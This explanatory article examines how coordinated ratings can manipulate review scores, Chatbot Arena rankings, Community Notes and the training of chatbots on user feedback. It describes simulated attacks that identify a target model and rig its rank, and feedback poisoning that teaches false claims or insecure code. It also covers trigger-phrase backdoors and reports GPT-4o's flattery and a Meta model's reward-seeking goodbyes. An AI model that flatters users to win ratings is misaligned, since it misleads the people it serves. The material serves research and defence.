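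Some evidence suggests that players' ratings affect sales. According to Operation Sports' *A New Report Shows Just How Much Steam Reviews Matter*, the marketing company Gamesight found that a sale becomes three times as likely when a game moves from "Mixed" to "Very Positive". But games with better labels are usually better games, which would sell more even if Steam hid the labels. Gamesight also sells services to game companies, so it has an interest in the finding.

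Carless asked players, which avoids the problem of comparing good games with bad ones but measures intentions instead of purchases. About 20% said any overall label below "Very Positive" would make them less likely to buy a game. A "Mixed" label would discourage about 51% in total, and "Mostly Negative" about 86%. Players were more forgiving about recent reviews. If these were worse than the overall score, 33% would look at them very carefully, while 47% might check them but knew that complaints are sometimes short-lived. The respondents were committed players who enter online giveaways and probably know more about review bombs than the average shopper.

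Valve and the players could both be right, because most of the review bombs that Valve marks barely change the label a shopper sees. In 40% of Ribeiro's games, reviews from the marked period made up less than 1% of the total. Even if all of them had been negative and Valve had counted them, a game at 85% would have dropped only to about 84%. Valve excludes these reviews from the score. A dispute also puts a game in the news, and some people who hear about it may buy a copy, which could hide lost sales.

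When protest reviews stay in a game's score, a large enough campaign should reduce sales even if no shopper reads a single review, because Steam features games less once they fall below 40%. Measuring this would require comparing the game's daily sales with those of similar games that nobody had attacked. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the protest from the effect of whatever caused it, as it was with *Helldivers 2*.

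## Experiments on how few votes can move a crowd rating

Past reviews cannot show how much one rating influences the next, because a good item would keep getting good ratings anyway. Experimenters can separate influence from quality by adding votes to randomly chosen items. Because the choice is random, a lasting difference in scores between those items and the rest must come from the added votes.

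### One early vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a five-month experiment on a news site where readers vote on comments. They could not name the site for legal reasons, but MIT News reported that it works much like Reddit. They randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments one up-vote, one down-vote or no vote as soon as it appeared.

The up-vote made the next person to see the comment 32% more likely to vote for it and raised its final score by 25% on average. The effect appeared under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under those about economics, IT or general news.

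The fake down-vote had no lasting effect. It made later readers more likely to vote the comment down, but it increased up-votes even more. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, comments given a fake down-vote finished slightly above untreated ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Some readers apparently wanted to correct a vote they thought unfair. Fake votes of either kind also led more people to vote, and people on this site mostly voted up, so attention alone tended to raise a score. Taylor (2013), summarizing the work in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reported little sign that the fake votes had attracted different kinds of voters, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

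Duncan Watts, who has run well-known experiments on social influence, asked whether the readiness to up-vote was peculiar to this site. A later experiment on Reddit suggested that it might be. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) added random votes to 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments between September 2013 and January 2014. An up-vote raised the final score of a post by 11% on average but had no reliable effect on comments. A down-vote lowered the scores of posts by 5% and comments by 37%. A few items with very high scores dominate these averages, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the down-voted items still scored significantly lower when the researchers left out the top 1%.

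The sites' layouts may explain the disagreement. Reddit sorts comments by score and by default shows only the top 200, so a comment with an early down-vote moves to where fewer people will see it. The site in the 2013 experiment sorted comments by time, according to Glenski and Weninger, so a down-voted comment stayed in view of people who might up-vote it.

Both experiments concern one vote on a comment that nobody was campaigning against, so they are little help in estimating the size of a review bomb's effect. But they do suggest that people can correct a bad rating only if they see both the rating and the item, and a chatbot's users can see neither.

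### Simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Arena cannot see other people's votes on a pair of answers either. Two studies from early 2025, when the site was still called Chatbot Arena, estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to change the ranking. Both teams warned the site months before publishing and worked on offline copies of the leaderboard.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated an attacker who votes only when the target model seems to be one of the two being compared. They estimated that changing the ranking would take roughly a thousand votes. Some of their results for leading models of the time follow.

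| Model | Change of rank | Votes it already had | Dishonest votes needed | Battles needed to cast them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1st to 2nd | 14,514 | 557 | 35,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3rd to 1st | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The target comes up in only about 1.5% of battles, so the attacker needs far more battles than votes. Limiting how often each person can vote would therefore greatly slow the attack.

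Min and colleagues looked for a way to make every battle useful to an attacker. They took about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, treated 90% of them as the existing record, and used the rest to represent honest people voting at the same time as the attacker. By also voting in battles that didn't include the model it was promoting, their simulated attacker could raise that model's rank with only hundreds of votes. In one demonstration, about 27,000 ordinary votes moved Phi-3-small up one place, while rigging moved it up 15.

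The two estimates seem similar but count votes differently. Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, whereas Huang and colleagues count only those in which the attacker thought the target was present. A fair comparison counts all battles, which gives hundreds in the first study and tens of thousands in the second.

#### Why votes on other models count

A vote can change a model's rank even if that model was not in the battle, because the site calculates all the scores together. Suppose models A and T have each had 100 battles with model B but none with each other. A won 62 of its battles and T won 60. By the Bradley–Terry formula, A scores about 85 points above B and T scores about 70 points above B, so A ranks above T. If someone then adds four votes for B against A, A has won 62 of 104 battles and its lead over B shrinks to about 68 points, which puts it below T.

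On the real leaderboard, chains of battles connect every model to every other, so any new vote shifts all the scores a little. An attacker who knows the current scores can work out which result would help the target model.

#### What hidden names protect

Hiding the models' names protects the ranking only while voters cannot tell which model wrote an answer. An attacker who guesses at random will hurt the target model as often as help it, so the votes cancel out. But Huang and colleagues identified a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy, and their simulated attacker was right 95% of the time, so nearly all of its votes went where it intended.

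Hiding which language model wrote a response protects ratings better against a crowd than against a specialist. Most of the pupils who gave DingTalk one star could not have joined a campaign that required them to identify a model from its prose.

### Arena's defences in 2026

When Huang and colleagues began working with the site, it already used Cloudflare's bot-blocking service, limited the rate of voting and looked for malicious users. It also threw out votes if an answer gave away the model's name. During the collaboration, it began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots. Since 17 September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has also removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

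The last of these matters most for a patient attacker, because a few hundred extra votes would not stand out. MessengerBot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026) put the main text leaderboard's total at 5,781,909 votes on 11 April 2026. By 22 November it was about 9.2 million, an average gain of about 15,000 a day, though Arena had collected some of those votes earlier. Seven hundred dishonest votes spread over a week would be less than 1% of the traffic, so a filter would have to detect them from the unusual voting patterns of particular people.

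Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists no new measure against manipulation between late April and October 2026, but one change in May probably made manipulation harder. Arena had been turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and it began to count the votes from those battles. These votes come from people who came to chat, and they dilute a campaign just as the extra reviews that Steam gets by prompting its players do. Arena found and corrected for two biases in these votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to.

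A newly listed model is the easiest target. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy dated 30 April, requires at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before the site lists a model. If a model had won half of 1,000 battles against opponents of equal strength, fifty dishonest wins would raise its score by about 17 points, which in November 2026 was more than half the gap between first and tenth place. The average model on the leaderboard had been in about 43,000 battles, and fifty dishonest wins would raise its score by less than half a point.

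Smaller leaderboards can set stricter rules. TTS Arena, which ranks artificial voices, explains in its guide to *Voting* that voters must sign in with an account at least 30 days old and listen to enough of both clips. Votes change the ratings only if the voices read a line from the site's own collection, not text the voter chose. If Arena adopted that last rule, it would lose the variety of real questions that makes its ranking interesting.

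#### Known distortions

In January 2025 the site said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking, and no confirmed case of outsiders rigging the votes seems to have become public since. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack would leave little public trace.

The documented distortions came from companies that make the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta tested on the site before releasing Llama 4, and argued that companies could inflate their scores by publishing only the best result. With 1,000 votes, a model's score has a standard error of about 11 points. If 27 equally good versions each had that many votes, the highest-scoring one would score about 22 points too high through luck alone.

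In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that the bias disappears quickly as a released model collects new votes, and promised to state openly that every company may test several versions. Since September 2025 it has marked the scores of models tested this way as preliminary until they collect enough new votes.

Meta had also entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customized to please voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" what the model was, and announced stricter rules. Nobody voted dishonestly in either episode, and Llama 4 ranked high because voters sincerely preferred its answers.

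Prediction markets now give people with no connection to an AI company a reason to interfere too, because traders can bet on which company will lead the ranking or what score a new model will reach. A page on Struct, a site that lists such markets, showed $77,500 in trading on whether the next Claude Mythos model would enter Arena's leaderboard with at least 1530 points. The security company Castle, which sells protection against bots, warns that a trader could profit from inflating a model's score.

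### How Community Notes rewards agreement between opponents

Arena counts all accepted votes the same, whoever casts them. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, was meant to be harder for one side to control. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X then decides which notes to show everyone using a bridging algorithm, which favors notes approved by raters who usually disagree. Meta uses the same core algorithm.

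The algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. It predicts the rating that user u will give to note n as

μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

Here μ is the general level of ratings on the site, about 0.17, i(u) is how generously the user rates, and i(n) is how helpful the note is. f(u) and f(n) are the positions of the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. The algorithm infers users' positions from the notes they have rated alike, without anyone labeling them as left or right. In practice, the scale usually corresponds to politics.

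The algorithm fits the model by finding the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty for values far from zero. The penalty on helpfulness is five times as large as the one on viewpoint. X publishes a note if i(n) reaches 0.40, f(n) lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

If half of the users are at +0.5 on the scale, half are at −0.5, and all have average generosity, the formula gives these results for a very large number of ratings.

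| Ratings | Helpfulness of the note | Viewpoint of the note | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of each side rate it helpful | 0.73 | 0 | Yes |
| One side all rate it helpful, the other all unhelpful | 0.33 | 1.0 | No |
| One side all rate it helpful, the other does not rate it | 0.37 | 0.92 | No |

The last note fails even though all its ratings are positive and a simple average would give it a perfect score. Those ratings could reflect either helpfulness or a shared viewpoint, and the algorithm attributes more of them to viewpoint because of the unequal penalties. Approval from a million more people on the same side would not change the result.

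The penalty also delays notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculated that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness, so even a note that every rater on both sides calls helpful needs nine ratings to reach 0.40. X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post.

Under this method, a helpful rating can hurt a note. If a generous user, whose ratings average 0.7, calls a note helpful, the rating is only 0.3 higher than expected. That is less than the 0.40 threshold, so the rating may push a note that has barely qualified back below it.

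### Simulated attacks on Community Notes

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated data so that they knew which notes deserved to appear. The data had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed as on the real site. Some of the raters coordinated to mark down helpful notes that leaned to one side, and rated everything else honestly.

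When these raters made up about 20% of the total, X's algorithm published none of the helpful notes they had targeted. Notes leaning the other way did about as well as before. A smaller group was enough if honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side. Depending on the conditions, between 5% and 19% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

X's filter should catch such saboteurs, since it ignores anyone whose ratings match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. It works when saboteurs are rare, because their ratings usually don't match the outcome. Once there are enough of them to decide the outcome, their ratings match it and the filter no longer excludes them. In a version of the experiment where saboteurs marked down helpful notes of every kind without coordinating, this happened when they reached about 12% of raters.

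Even with no saboteurs and no polarization, the simulated system failed to publish 30–40% of the helpful notes. When everyone rated every note in a separate test, this fell to about 1%, so the usual shortage of ratings probably caused many of these failures.

#### A fifth of all raters, or ten accounts

The average note in the simulation had 92 ratings, so a fifth of them came to about 18. A campaign would need a fifth of all raters only to suppress everything on one side. X's data from June 2025 contained about 1.15 million raters, so that would take about 230,000 people.

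Laprevotte's estimate for individual notes is close to this. He took 10,000 notes that the core algorithm had published and 10,000 still waiting, added ratings from coordinated accounts, and calculated how many notes would change status.

| | Up to 5 accounts | Up to 10 accounts | Up to 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published notes removed by established accounts | 66.4% | 82.9% | 92.6% |
| Published notes removed by new accounts | 48.4% | 69.1% | 84.9% |
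| Waiting notes published by established accounts | 4.0% | 18.3% | 66.5% |
| Waiting notes published by new accounts | 2.1% | 32.1% | 69.5% |

A single established account could remove 24.4% of the published notes. Removal is easy because X publishes a note as soon as it qualifies, and many notes never score far above the threshold. In Laprevotte's version of the model, the median helpfulness of the notes X had published was 0.416, just above the required 0.40.

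These percentages are approximate and apply only to the core algorithm. Laprevotte had to rebuild it, and his version approved about 60% of the notes that the real one had published. He also assumed that new accounts could choose which side they appeared to be on, so the figures for those accounts are a worst case. X has more than one scoring method, so a note that falls below the threshold in the core algorithm might still pass in the full system.

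Making notes harder to remove can make them easier to promote falsely. Laprevotte proposes that X also publish a note if the ratings behind it are at least as strong as those behind five earlier published notes. With this rule added, one established account could remove only 5.6% of the published notes, but five could get 17.7% of the waiting notes published, up from 4.0% without the rule. A further safeguard narrows that gap, but X would then publish fewer notes and publish them later.

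#### Imitating disagreement

The most fundamental attack on the method is for a single group to pose as both sides. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied this with real data in *Gaming Consensus*. Some of them work on Community Notes for X, so they have an interest in its reputation but also know things about its defences that outsiders don't. They showed that coordinated accounts can take up positions across the scale of viewpoints and then agree on a target. The algorithm cannot detect that their earlier disagreements were staged.

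Fewer than ten such ratings could lift up to 10.7% of the notes in the lower half for helpfulness over the threshold. No note that X had labeled "not helpful" could be lifted with so few. Selvam and colleagues estimated that attacking one note with ten accounts would cost $30.50, including $30 for a month of phone service, because X requires each rater to verify a phone number.

X has several defences outside the core algorithm:

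- It looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes, and can drop their ratings.
- It recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and makes notes that do badly wait for more ratings.
- It requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale.
- It recalculates the score from only the ratings that X itself asked people for, and blocks a note if the result is very different.

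The minimum for each side does little against a group whose accounts already pose as both sides. X added the last defence as a result of this research, and it looks the most promising because attackers cannot choose when X asks for their ratings. If X asked 1% of raters about each note, a group would need a hundred times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into the sample, which would raise its phone costs from $30 to $3,000 per note. Honest volunteers could still rate any note they like.

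Openness complicates the defence of both systems. X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says the site has released its ranking code and part of its data so that anyone can audit the results. Attackers can use this material to test their methods, but these researchers also needed it to measure the weaknesses.

### Detection, rivals and the work of organizing

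Most of these simulations hold everything else fixed while the attacker acts. Real platforms look for suspicious accounts, and repeating an attack makes detection more likely. Ten accounts that rate one note together may pass for a coincidence. If they do so on fifty notes, X's check for accounts that rate together has much more evidence, just as repeated jobs gave away the paid reviewers on Dianping. A group could lower the cost of $30.50 a note by reusing its accounts, but that would also make them easier to find.

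Opponents also respond to manipulation. When X wrongly publishes a note, many more people see it and some will rate it unhelpful, so it may soon disappear again. Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that their static test leaves this out. A note that attackers have removed may not recover in the same way, because the public no longer sees it and fewer people will defend it. It is more like a down-voted comment on Reddit than a down-voted comment on the site in the 2013 experiment. On Arena, two groups of fans could cancel out each other's votes, but each would first have to suspect that the other was organizing votes.

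The simulations also assume that an attacker can add voters at will. In the simulation by Huang and colleagues, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 206,000 battles. If 1,000 volunteers shared the work and spent ten seconds on each battle, each would need about 34 minutes. In that time, each volunteer would see the right model about three times and would have to recognize it, whereas each *Helldivers 2* reviewer had to act only once.

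An organizer could use bots, but the login and bot checks are meant to stop them. A public appeal for volunteers would bring in more people, but the platform's staff could see it too. A group of ten people who already know one another avoids both problems. Ten ratings can decide whether a note appears on Community Notes, so a small group coordinating in a private chat may be more dangerous there than a viral video asking for volunteers.

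## Experiments on user feedback that retrains a model

A site that discovers rigged votes can discard them and recalculate its scores. Removing the effect of rigged ratings from a trained model is much harder, because training spreads that effect across billions of numbers that together determine every answer. The company would have to return to an earlier version or train the model again, and until then users would keep getting the changed answers.

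### From a thumbs-up to a new model

Before a rating can change a model, the company has to record it with the conversation, select it for training, train on it and release the result. Meta has published two unusually detailed accounts of these steps. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Meta AI, the company's general chatbot. Users can give any answer a heart, but only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers built a training set of one million recorded examples, chosen so that 10% of them had hearts.

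A campaign would not need many hearts because they are so rare. A thousand organized hearts would match what Meta normally receives from a million messages. Campaigners have to outnumber only the people who rate answers, who are far fewer than the people who read them.

Companies rarely train on everything they record. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta selected conversations for the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Software removed conversations that broke privacy or safety rules, grouped the rest by meaning, and dropped near-duplicates. It also limited each character to 3% of the sample. If thousands of campaigners sent the same message, the software would probably remove most of their conversations as near-duplicates.

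Han and colleagues used the hearts to build a reward model, a second model that estimates how likely an answer is to get a heart. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made it more likely to write the one with the highest score. Two other reward models, based on expert annotators' judgements, scored answers for helpfulness and safety. The researchers gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and compared three versions in which hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Such figures are rare, and the help pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't include any.

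A company can also skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the ratings. This is simpler, and most of the experiments below did it this way.

Ratings can matter again just before release, when a company tries a new version on some of its users. Han and colleagues tested each of their three versions on a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The version trained without hearts received about 1,000 hearts, the version that gave them a weight of 0.1 received 1,097, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 1,280. A campaign could easily supply the difference of about 97 hearts between the two lowest. But random assignment would scatter its members across all three versions, so they could favour one only if they could recognize it, much as a dishonest voter on Arena has to recognize a model.

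Companies differ greatly in how quickly feedback changes the model people use. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Cursor, a programming tool, can release a new version of its coding model every five hours. Most of its feedback comes from what programmers do. These signals include whether someone kept a suggested edit or sent a dissatisfied reply, according to the machine-learning site Daily Dose of DS, which dates Cursor's description to March 2026. For its autocomplete model, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step. At that speed, organized users could try something in the morning and look for its effect in the afternoon, which is the closest that in-product feedback comes to a visible score.

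Some training on mathematics and programming uses no ratings, because a program can check whether the model's answers are correct. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, a 2026 paper, argues that a training algorithm called GRPO resists poisoned preferences because it uses such checks and needs no outside labels. However, the protection comes from the checks rather than GRPO itself. Meta used a variant of GRPO to train its characters with rewards from a model of people's preferences, because no program can check whether a conversation is engaging.

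### An attacker who can only ask and rate

In most earlier experiments on poisoned feedback, the attacker could write the answers as well as rate them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), an MIT-led study, limited the attacker to what any chatbot user can do, which is to ask the model anything and rate its answers.

Users can reward only answers that the model gives, so the attack uses the randomness in the model's output to teach it something new. The attacker words a request so that the model sometimes gives its ordinary answer and sometimes a false one, then rates the false answer up and the ordinary one down. An even mix works best, because training has little left to change if the model already gives the false answer every time. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of trials, and two smaller models did so in 47% and 68%. The researchers tested only this prompting step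 on GPT-5 and did not train it.

The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an openly available model with seven billion parameters, and repeated the tests on Qwen 2.5-7B, a model of similar size. The usual training set had 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary preferences.

The main training method, KTO, works with separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For each answer, it measures how much training has changed the model's readiness to give it:

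r = log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model).

Training then tries to make the following quantity small:

1 − σ(f × β × (r − z)).

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, β is a constant that the trainer chooses, and z measures the model's overall drift from the original. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. The quantity shrinks when an answer with a thumbs-up becomes more likely or an answer with a thumbs-down becomes less likely. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is true or why somebody liked it.

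After training, the researchers asked the model ordinary questions without the attacker's special wording. For some questions, the model chose between a true and a false statement, and for others it answered freely.

| What the attacker promoted | Chose it when offered two answers | Produced it in free answers |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about an invented animal | 51–65% | Little or no effect |
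| False financial news | 81% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

Before training, the model chose the false claim about the animal only 5% of the time. The figure rose from 51% to 65% when the attacker's requests also contained the question that the researchers would later ask. The model was already unreliable on financial news, choosing the false headline 34% of the time before training.

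The model's results on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, so a company that checked only for a drop in overall ability before release would probably miss the attack.

#### Why the choice between two answers overstates the effect

Random guessing would select the false claim about the animal half the time. The rise from 5% to 51% therefore shows that training removed the model's preference for the true statement, but it doesn't show that the model came to prefer the false one. The figures of 65% and 81% are better evidence of that. However, people seldom ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements.

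When the model answered freely, it mostly gave the same answers as before the attack. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of up to 5,000 examples, with up to 40% of them poisoned, and the false facts still did not take hold. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, false facts appeared in 16% of free answers, but a company would probably notice a campaign that supplied half of its ratings.

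The training method can teach false facts. When the researchers put false statements directly into the training set with good ratings, as an insider could, the model chose them in 97% of the two-answer tests and repeated them in 93% of free-form answers. An ordinary user has more difficulty because the model learns the claim during an odd, staged exchange, and what it learns carries over poorly to a plain question.

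Insecure code carried over much better. The code turned off a check on a website's security certificate, which can let an eavesdropper read private data. With 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote it in 60% of programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model already knew both ways of writing the code, so training only had to change its default, whereas a new fact has to displace existing knowledge. If they are right, organized ratings could change a model's habits more easily than its facts. But one kind of code is not much evidence, and feedback may affect tone or political caution differently.

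#### A second training method

Hillel and colleagues repeated the experiment on the invented animal with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of answers, as when a user picks the better of two. They report 11% for the false claim in two-answer tests and 5% in free answers. They call this comparable to the KTO result of 51–65%, but it is far lower. Their wording doesn't make clear whether 11% is the rate or the increase, but even an increase of 11 points would bring the rate only to about 16%.

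DPO tries to make this quantity small, using the same r as before:

−log σ(β × (r for the preferred answer − r for the rejected answer)).

Only the difference between the two answers matters. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a particular true sentence and a 0.001% chance of writing a particular false one. If training lowers the first probability to 0.001% and raises the second to 0.002%, the false sentence is now twice as likely as the true one. But the model will hardly ever write either, so users will almost always see some other answer.

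*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO to train two models on preference pairs, 10% of which favoured an answer hostile to AI over a neutral one. Afterwards the models preferred the hostile answer in about 99% of the poisoned training pairs, up from less than 7%. In new tests, poisoning raised the attack's success rate on both models, but the rates remained limited. The paper suggests that this is because DPO rewards a relative preference without directly making the poisoned answer likely.

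Still, DPO does not reliably protect a model from poisoned feedback. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used it to train 22 models on preference data, 3% of which they had poisoned to reward mentioning a brand or a political topic whenever the user's question ended with a certain short phrase. The share of answers that mentioned the target rose by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by about 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were not consistently safer. The attacker in these tests could rewrite the preferred answers, which a chatbot user cannot do, but results varied so much between models that tests on Zephyr are not a safe basis for predicting how ChatGPT or Claude would react.

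None of these experiments tested a commercial system. Hillel and colleagues say companies may have safeguards that outsiders cannot evaluate, and that they have contacted major providers about the attack. Their simulated company trained on every rating it received, with no filter for near-duplicates, no reward model and no competing signals for helpfulness or safety. OpenAI and Meta both describe training that combines several signals. It is unknown how much of the effect would remain under such training.

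### The number of poisoned examples and their share

A large company's many honest ratings may protect its model less than they would protect an average score. The mean score of an app with 100,000 ratings hardly moves when 100 people give it one star. In the test on false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, up from a baseline of 34%. With 200 poisoned examples in a set of 2,000, the figure was 81%. The poisoned share was about 1% in the first case and 10% in the second, but the rise above the baseline was only about a sixth smaller in the first.

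Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) had found something similar in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, when they added poisoned documents to the text from which a model first learns language. The documents trained the model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. The researchers trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones more text, as developers normally do. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

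The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to behave. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when they came with a trigger phrase. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

Clean examples can reduce the poisoned share of the training data without contradicting the poisoned examples. In the fine-tuning experiment, almost all the extra clean data consisted of harmless requests, which taught the model nothing about how to respond to the trigger. Hillel and colleagues explain their result similarly. Their poisoned ratings all pushed the model toward one false headline, while the ordinary ratings concerned other subjects and changed it in unrelated ways.

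A simplified calculation shows when honest ratings should help. Suppose that P poisoned ratings favour a false claim and that a company has C ordinary ratings, a fraction q of which concern the same subject and favour the true answer. If every rating pushes equally hard, the net push toward the false claim is

P − qC.

If nobody else rates answers on the subject, q is 0, and 100 poisoned ratings have the same effect among 10,000 ordinary ratings as among 10 million. If 0.1% of ordinary ratings concern the subject, 10,000 ordinary ratings reduce the net push from 100 to 90, while a million reverse it to −900. Real training is not additive like this, because a model learns less from the hundredth example of something than from the first.

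All ratings of an app go into the same score, so every honest rating helps offset a campaign. When ratings are used to train a chatbot, a campaign's effect should depend mostly on the number of poisoned ratings if it targets an obscure subject, and more on their share of all ratings if it targets a quality that appears in nearly every conversation, such as friendliness or length. A few hundred people might therefore affect what a chatbot says about a small company that nobody else asks about, but to make it ruder to everyone, they would have to outweigh all the users who prefer it polite.

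#### Does the finding carry over to ratings?

The evidence that a roughly fixed number of poisoned ratings is enough, however many clean ratings there are, comes mainly from the financial news test, which used at most 10,000 clean examples and a choice between two answers. Open-ended answers seem to require many more poisoned ratings, since 5,000 of them produced false facts only 16% of the time. No published experiment has kept the number of poisoned ratings fixed while increasing the number of clean ones into the millions.

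Souly and colleagues also studied an easier task than the one a rating campaign faces. An attacker who writes a document can specify the words a model should produce, while a rater can only judge an existing answer as better or worse than it might have been. Clean data did not compete with the attack's trigger phrases, whereas people running a campaign usually want to change the answers to questions that others also ask. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the finding as limited to simple backdoors that cause low-stakes behaviour.

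Theoretical work is also somewhat reassuring. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites an analysis by Nika and colleagues, who found that an attacker may have to add many poisoned preferences to mislead a model that learns from a fixed collection. Fu and colleagues found that an attack's effect grew with the poisoned share of the data. Their finding does not show whether the share or the number of poisoned preferences matters, because both rise together in a collection of a given size.

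The effects of poisoning may also fade with further training. When Souly and colleagues continued training a model on clean text, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had introduced the backdoor. If a company keeps retraining a model on new ratings, the effect of an old campaign might fade in the same way, unless the campaigners kept going.

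### What feedback has done to working products

The best evidence from a working product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, described in the first section, which involved no attack. The update, which added users' thumbs ratings to the training signals, made the model flatter its users. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and added fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, though the company has seen cases in which memory made flattery worse.

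OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery before the update, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. Results on tests of mathematics, programming and general chat looked good. After the release, OpenAI spent the weekend watching how people used the new version. Late on Sunday it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This was quicker than restoring the old version, which took about a day.

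People who rate a model sincerely and separately can still push it in the same direction if they share a weakness for the same kind of answer. Ordinary ratings already favor warmth and praise, so it would be hard to tell how much a campaign for more of either had contributed. A campaign for blunter answers would first have to overcome that preference.

In response, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when tests on users went well. In its first statement on the episode, it said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let interested users try some models early. Volunteers choose themselves, so an organized group could make up a much larger share of an early trial than of a random sample. But volunteers would also tell the company more than users can with a thumbs button, and they might have noticed the flattery.

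#### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues compared three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, so they could separate the effect of ratings from other changes more clearly than OpenAI could. The version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more hearts than the version that gave hearts no weight, but scored 16% lower on helpfulness. With a weight of 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell by 4%. Safety scores also fell somewhat in both.

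The model became more cheerful, and it also said goodbye more often. The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it kept wishing people a good day when they had typed only gibberish. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The reward model did not separate what people liked from words that happened to appear alongside it.

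Campaign organizers could run into the same problem. If thousands of people gave a thumbs-down to every answer to protest a price rise, the ratings would not show that the protest was about prices, and the model might learn to avoid the topics of those conversations instead. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, which suggests that this kind of training teaches a model to prefer a tone more readily than it teaches a specific claim.

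#### Why Meta stopped short of optimizing thumbs-ups

Nie and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion after developing 15 versions of the model for Meta's characters. They tested models that predicted several user signals, including hearts, thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs and whether the person continued the conversation. They judged such models unsuitable as direct targets for training, for these reasons:

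- Users seldom reward a useful clarifying question and save their thumbs-up for the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery and good wishes are common.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, attract a different mix of ratings from others, such as making images. The predictor can score well by recognizing the activity without judging the answer.
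- A thumbs-up may reflect how the user felt about the earlier conversation more than the quality of the last answer.

All of these biases arise from honest ratings. Because of them, Meta relied mainly on trained annotators, who compared pairs of answers. It still used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation as additional scores when choosing among candidate answers for training examples. A campaign of thumbs-ups could still affect that choice, but only among answers the model had already written, and the annotators' preferences would also count.

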